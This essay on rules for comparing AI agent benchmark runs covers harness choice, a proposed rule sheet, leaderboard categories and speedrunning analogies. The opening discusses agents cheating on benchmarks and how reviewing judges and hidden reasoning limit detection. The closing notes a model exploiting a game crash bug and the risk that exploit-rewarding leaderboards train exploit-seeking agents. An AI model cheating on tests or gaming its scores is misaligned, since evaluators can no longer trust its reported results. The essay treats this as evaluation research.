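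*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers a much larger sample, with 3,810 passing attempts across 29 combinations of model and benchmark. It separates undeserved passes with good evidence of cheating from those without it, which matters because a faulty test can pass an honest wrong answer. Internet access differed between the combinations, so a higher rate of cheating in one might only reflect more opportunity to cheat. The study also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't identify agents that a broken test wrongly failed.

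The share of runs that reviewers flag isn't the same as the reviewers' error rate. To measure that, somebody has to give them logs already known to be honest or dishonest and count the mistakes. Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 16 of 464 passes involve cheating, and a judge catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 5% of the honest runs:

16 × 0.90 ≈ 14 real cases

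448 × 0.05 ≈ 22 false alarms

About 61% of the flagged runs would be honest, so a person should check each one before anyone cancels a score. A person should also read a sample of the unflagged runs, because the judge would miss one or two cheats.

Reviewers can read only what the harness records. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in ARC Prize's normal test, so ARC Prize studied a separate run in which the model was encouraged to explain itself. That run helps show how GPT-5.5 approaches the games, but not what it was thinking in the normal test. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's saved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize. Reviewers can still study the moves and any visible notes, but not the saved reasoning, which probably contributed most to Astra's best score.

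## Writing comparable rules for agent runs

Two honest, well-documented runs may still not be comparable if their developers followed different rules. People argue most about which harness a leaderboard should use. There are four main answers, and a score means something different under each.

### Which harness should a leaderboard use?

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same minimal harness. It argues that this Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 Follow-up* makes a similar case for giving Claude little help. A minimal harness keeps a model's weaknesses visible because no engineer has built a tool to cover them. People take law exams and driving tests without help for much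 the same reason, even if they will have help later.

But the same harness can suit one model better than another. GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier reasoning after every move, although OpenAI had trained it with that reasoning available. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also discusses whether ARC Prize called Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the two models faced different conditions even in the shared harness.

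OpenAI advises developers to call its models through its newer interface, the Responses API, to retain reasoning and to use compaction. It also recommends comparing models on tests that use these settings, which best match how customers use ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. This is good advice for anyone choosing a product, since a test that switches off a standard feature measures a setup customers don't use. It is less helpful for comparing models from different companies, because the settings are OpenAI's own and a rival's may preserve more or less information.

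ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He concedes that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

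His rule is practical because checking whether a setting is available to every customer is something anyone can do, while it is harder to check why a company developed the setting. Reporting the settings doesn't show how large a gap they caused. ARC Prize could measure the gap for GPT-6 Astra only because it ran the model in both harnesses. It now plans to use both for its leaderboard.

Even when the settings are public, readers can easily compare scores that aren't comparable. The Decoder, for example, puts Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%, although the scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games.

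Some developers would rather see the best harness anyone can build. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 finished every level using the project's open-source harness, and compares that score with the model's official 30.16%. Strands Agents says the gap shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. But the two scores probably cover different tasks, because outside developers don't have the semi-private games used for the official score.

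The argument for allowing any harness is still good. People who need a job done will give a model the best tools they have, so a test with a minimal harness can badly underestimate what they will achieve. But the score then depends on the model, the engineers, and how closely they fitted the harness to the game.

An agent that writes its own harness avoids much of that problem. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes four agents told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in a newly generated world. Nobody assigned roles or wrote a plan. The agents coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory, and wrote and debugged 2,783 programs. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers could have stopped the run at any time but never intervened.

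This is strong evidence that the model can build what it needs for a long game. But the agents used Mineflayer, an existing library for Minecraft bots. It lets a program read the surroundings and control a player directly, so the agents didn't have to interpret a picture or steer with a mouse.

They also died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes across the team. They spent about 13 of the 27 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Minecraft lets players return after dying, but with one life each, as in NetHack, the team would almost certainly have failed.

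*AutoHarness* (2026) describes a more systematic method, in which a model repeatedly revises its harness code using feedback from the game. A leaderboard that accepts such a harness should count the practice games towards the agent's budget, since a human engineer's test runs would provide the same kind of help.

| Harness | What the score measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal harness | How models cope with the same bare interface | The interface may fit one company's training better |
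| The provider's settings | How well a model works as its company offers it | Better memory management can look like better reasoning |
| The best anyone can build | How far a model and its engineers can get together | Engineers may have prepared for this particular game |
| One the agent writes | Whether a model can build the tools it needs and use them | The starting library may already do much of the work |

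A company choosing a model to buy should look at scores obtained with the provider's settings or the best available harness. A researcher studying what a model can do with very little support should prefer scores from a minimal harness, and neither has a reason to use the other's score instead.

### A rule sheet for agents

Tool-assisted speedrunners can state a category's rules briefly. CasualPokePlayer submitted a run of Pokémon Red whose goal is to finish the game with the fewest possible presses of the A button, and as fast as that number of presses allows. The rules allow every glitch except corrupting the saved data. The route needs 29 presses, four fewer than an earlier one.

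The submission form adds the technical details. The form for *styng's PC Sonic Mania "Encore Mode" in 27:23.417* (styng, 2026), a run of a platform game, lists the game version, the emulation software and its version, and the starting condition. It also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the game file, so others can check that they have the same copy. The "rerecord count" of 26,499 is roughly the number of times the player went back to an earlier point and recorded over what followed. An agent run needs a similar count of retries.

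The sheet below adapts this format to agents. It is a new proposal, and no leaderboard uses it. The last column shows the entries for an example category in Pokémon Red.

| Item | What the rules should state | Example category |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and end | When the run starts and what finishes it | From switching on the console to the Hall of Fame |
| Game version and seed | Release, emulator, file hash and who chooses the seed | English release, named emulator, no chosen seed |
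| Observation | Everything the harness shows the model | Unaltered screenshots |
| Controls | Every action and tool | The console's eight buttons, no navigator or code |
| Memory | What the harness keeps, summarises and drops | The provider's general settings and the model's own notes |
| Outside knowledge | Guides, hints, web access, source code and likely training data | No guide or web, but the model has probably read walkthroughs |
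| Glitches | Which are banned, and the default for unlisted ones | Any glitch the buttons can trigger |
| Retries and saved states | Where play can resume, and how many attempts count | The game's own saves only, five attempts announced beforehand |
| Human and other help | Who may assist, including other models | None during a run, and a list of earlier tests on this game |
| Clock and budget | What decides the ranking, and the spending limit | Share of attempts finished, then median game time, with $1,000 per attempt |
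| Proof | What the developer must publish | Full video, action log, harness code and the provider's record of calls |

People will dispute where explaining the controls ends and giving advice begins. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes the harness in which ARC Prize let Astra run code, and includes a prompt for NetHack. Most of the prompt's tips explain the interface, for example that the agent must type a word one character at a time. Another is to look for the stairs down to the next level, which is the beginning of a strategy. One test could be whether the same advice would help in several unrelated games. "Read the last message carefully" would pass, while the tip about stairs would help mainly in dungeon games. The safest policy is to publish the whole prompt, so that readers can disagree with the classification.

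Saved states need a strict rule because their effect varies so much between games. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to earlier game states after it loses. Within 100 steps, the agent scored 15 times as much in Mario as it did without saved states, but only 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. No standard correction could convert scores between the two kinds of run, so runs with and without saved states need separate rankings.

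Ranking runs by time rather than by steps can change who wins. In the PokéAgent competition, Karten and colleagues ranked the teams that finished the route by elapsed time, and Heatz won with 1,608 steps. Deepest came fifth but took the fewest steps, 649. Heatz's small neural networks acted quickly, while Deepest's language model took longer over each decision. Deepest had no claim to first place, because the organisers had chosen elapsed time as the main measure before they saw the results, when they could not have used the choice to pick the winner.

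The $1,000 limit in the example comes from a rough estimate. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports a cost of $93.87 for 2,000 decisions, or 4.7 cents each. At that price, $1,000 pays for about 21,000 decisions. OpenAI's o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps, although one of its steps may not be equivalent to one of Hu's decisions.

### Five runs on the sheet

Three of the Pokémon runs described earlier show how the sheet works. The Gemini column covers the second run of 2025, after Zhang had stopped changing the harness.

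| Item | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jev | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and end | Finish the game | Finish the game | Finish the game |
| Game version and seed | Pokémon Blue | Pokémon Red | Pokémon FireRed |
| Observation | Screen information as text, minimap | Options prepared by the harness | Raw screenshots |
| Controls | Buttons, path-finder, boulder helper | A choice from the list | No navigation aids, other details unpublished |
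| Memory | Summaries, with a critic | As set by the public code | Unpublished |
| Outside knowledge | Training data, no guide supplied | A guide | Training data, no maps supplied |
| Glitches | No known rule | No known rule | No known rule |
| Retries and saved states | Second full run | Number of attempts unknown | Number of attempts unpublished |
| Human and other help | Harness developed on the same game | Coaching by Claude Opus 5 | Unpublished |
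| Clock and budget | 406.5 hours | Under a week | Steps and cost unpublished |
| Proof | Live stream | Live video and public code | A 52-second time-lapse |

The entry about Jev's guide comes from *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, by Jev's developer, Mathiesen, who jokes that Jev found its way only because it had a guide. His page also links to the source code and a live video that shows each decision with the odds Jev gave it. Anthropic published much less evidence for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* is a 52-second time-lapse of the whole game, which is far too short for anyone to check the route or count the retries.

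The two NetHack results need their own table.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Antithesis's search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and end | Win a game | Find a sequence of inputs that wins |
| Game version and seed | Version 3.6.7, seed set by a public server | Many different seeds |
| Observation | The terminal | The result of each path it tries |
| Controls | Keys, sent through programs Astra wrote | Keys, partly chosen at random |
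| Memory | Files written by Astra | Earlier states of the game |
| Outside knowledge | Source code and training data | Strategy written into the task specification |
| Glitches | No known rule | No known rule |
| Retries and saved states | Third game, no reloading | Can return to any earlier moment |
| Human and other help | A person started the project but wrote no code | People and AI agents prepared the search |
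| Clock and budget | 37,140 game turns | Five minutes for each seed |
| Proof | Server record and all three games | Company's account, with inputs that can be replayed |

Kenny links to the server's record of Astra's win and lets readers explore its two unsuccessful games as well.

The five runs make ten pairs. Six pair a Pokémon run with a NetHack run, and these would not be comparable even with a common clock. Of the other four, only Gemini and Jev could share a leaderboard for ordinary play. They played nearly identical versions of a game to the same endpoint, and both times are in hours. They could be ranked on a leaderboard that allowed any harness, with Jev first, because a week is only 168 hours.

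That ranking would be provisional until Mathiesen reported how many attempts Jev made and whether the week included them. It would also rank complete systems, so Jev's entry should name Opus 5 too. A leaderboard that banned coaching or prepared options couldn't include Jev.

Fable 5 can't be ranked with them because it played a remake and its time is unpublished. Its win may still be better evidence of a model's abilities than Jev's win.

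Astra and the Antithesis search belong in separate categories. Astra's win would be valid in a category that allows saved states, although it used none, but Astra would have no chance there against a search that often finishes in under two minutes. The search couldn't enter a category for single-life games. Ryan and colleagues present their result as beating "the frontier" on NetHack, a claim that is fair only in a category that allows saved states.

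### Can every laboratory come first?

With only two choices for each of the 11 items on the sheet, the rules would allow 2,048 categories. Every laboratory could then find a category in which it came first, and most of those wins would mean nothing.

This can happen without dishonesty. The PokéAgent competition had one winner by time and another by steps. The fastest team that relied purely on a language model and its harness, anthonys, finished in 1 hour 29 minutes. Faldor and colleagues describe their Minecraft run as, to their knowledge, the first autonomous completion by AI agents using only the standard library, without a world scouted in advance or other game-specific tools made by people. Each condition is relevant, and the researchers were right to state them all, but together they define a category with only one entry.

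Speedrunners face the same temptation and control it by making a few categories prominent. A leaderboard for agents could use four:

| Category | Harness | Saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The provider's general settings, with nothing written for the game | No |
| Shared | The same minimal harness for every model | No |
| Open | Any disclosed harness, guide or coach | No |
| Tool-assisted | Any disclosed harness | Yes |

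The provider's settings are the best default because readers who see a model's name beside a score will probably assume the model ran much as its company offers it. Developers of models without such settings could use a public harness that retains reasoning and summarises long conversations. Researchers who want every model to have the same interface could still use the shared category.

Harnesses that agents write for themselves would go in the open category, with a label. They wouldn't get their own category because an engineer can influence the design with one sentence in a prompt, so a reviewer may struggle to confirm that no person contributed.

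Each run would also appear in any looser category whose rules it satisfies, just as a run that collects all 120 stars in Super Mario 64 meets the rules for the 1-star category. This would eliminate many empty victories, because a laboratory with an elaborate harness couldn't claim first place in the open category if somebody else had done better with the default settings.

Every published score should have a short label describing how it was obtained. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 result would read "99.9%, provider settings, high effort, semi-private games, one run, $18,817". ARC Prize already labels each score with its harness. It also published results for all six effort levels, so readers can see that this score was the best of several.

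A label doesn't help when people quote the score without it. OpenAI opened its launch announcement for Astra with the 99.9% and didn't mention the harness there. Leaderboard maintainers can require a label on their own page, but they can't make journalists or advertisers copy it. The best they can do is choose a default score that misleads as little as possible when it appears alone.

The categories also don't stop a company from rehearsing in private and submitting only when it expects to win. Announcing the number of official attempts in advance doesn't reveal the unofficial ones. Testing on games the company has never seen makes rehearsal less useful, but somebody has to create those games and keep them secret.

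### Where speedrunning is a poor model

Most speedrunners can practise a game thousands of times for little money. One official run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize reimburses outside developers up to $2,500 for running a new high-scoring system that it verifies. Its rules allow such a system to cost $10,000 to run, so the reimbursement might cover only a quarter of the cost.

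High costs reduce competition and also make false results harder to catch. Speedrunners caught several false records because they knew the game well and had tried to match the times themselves. Few people outside the large companies can afford to repeat a full agent run often enough to develop that kind of experience.

A partial run like Hu's in Pokémon Sapphire, which took about seven hours, is affordable and can test whether a model reads the screen as claimed, but not whether it usually finishes the game. At the same price and speed, five attempts of 20,000 decisions each would cost about $4,700 and take 15 days.

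Money also affects what people publish. A speedrunner who loses a record usually loses only a ranking, while an AI company may lose customers. Jev's page also advertises Mathiesen's employer, Frigade, whose product guides people through software. Speedrunning communities often let competitors moderate one another, but few people would trust a leaderboard on which OpenAI and Anthropic approved each other's results. Agent benchmarks therefore need checkers who don't work for any of the ranked companies.

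Another difference is that speedrunners race on games whose routes anyone can study. A benchmark for learning or discovery loses much of its value once its solutions are public. Its organisers can publish the rules, the harness and the scoring code, but they have to hide at least some of the games, so outsiders can't repeat the official test.

Using a less famous game doesn't necessarily avoid this. Hu found that Fable 5's memory of walkthroughs was as complete for Pokémon Sapphire's region as for FireRed's. Hu's further test, in *The Brave Wanderer*, kept the model and harness but used a Chinese translation of Pokémon Edición Team Rocket, a fan-made Spanish game released in January 2026. This better separates play from memory. But Hu also published a full video of the run, which later models may learn from, so each new game may be useful for only a short time.

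Speedrunners also prize exploits that evaluators may want to discourage. After GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue found the bug that crashes NetHack, Thacker used the crash to duplicate items and took the high score on the NetHack 5.0 leaderboard. He described openly how he had done it, and many players would enjoy it as a clever hack. A company evaluating an agent for office work might be alarmed if the same model looked for memory bugs to raise its scores.

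None of the five runs on the sheet has a known rule about such exploits. Companies may also train models to do well on popular leaderboards, so a leaderboard that rewards every exploit may encourage them to produce agents that look for exploits elsewhere. Evaluators can still study how well agents exploit games by telling them which exploits they may use and ranking those runs separately. In the default category, evaluators may reasonably ban a glitch that speedrunners would celebrate, as long as they tell the agent before the run starts.
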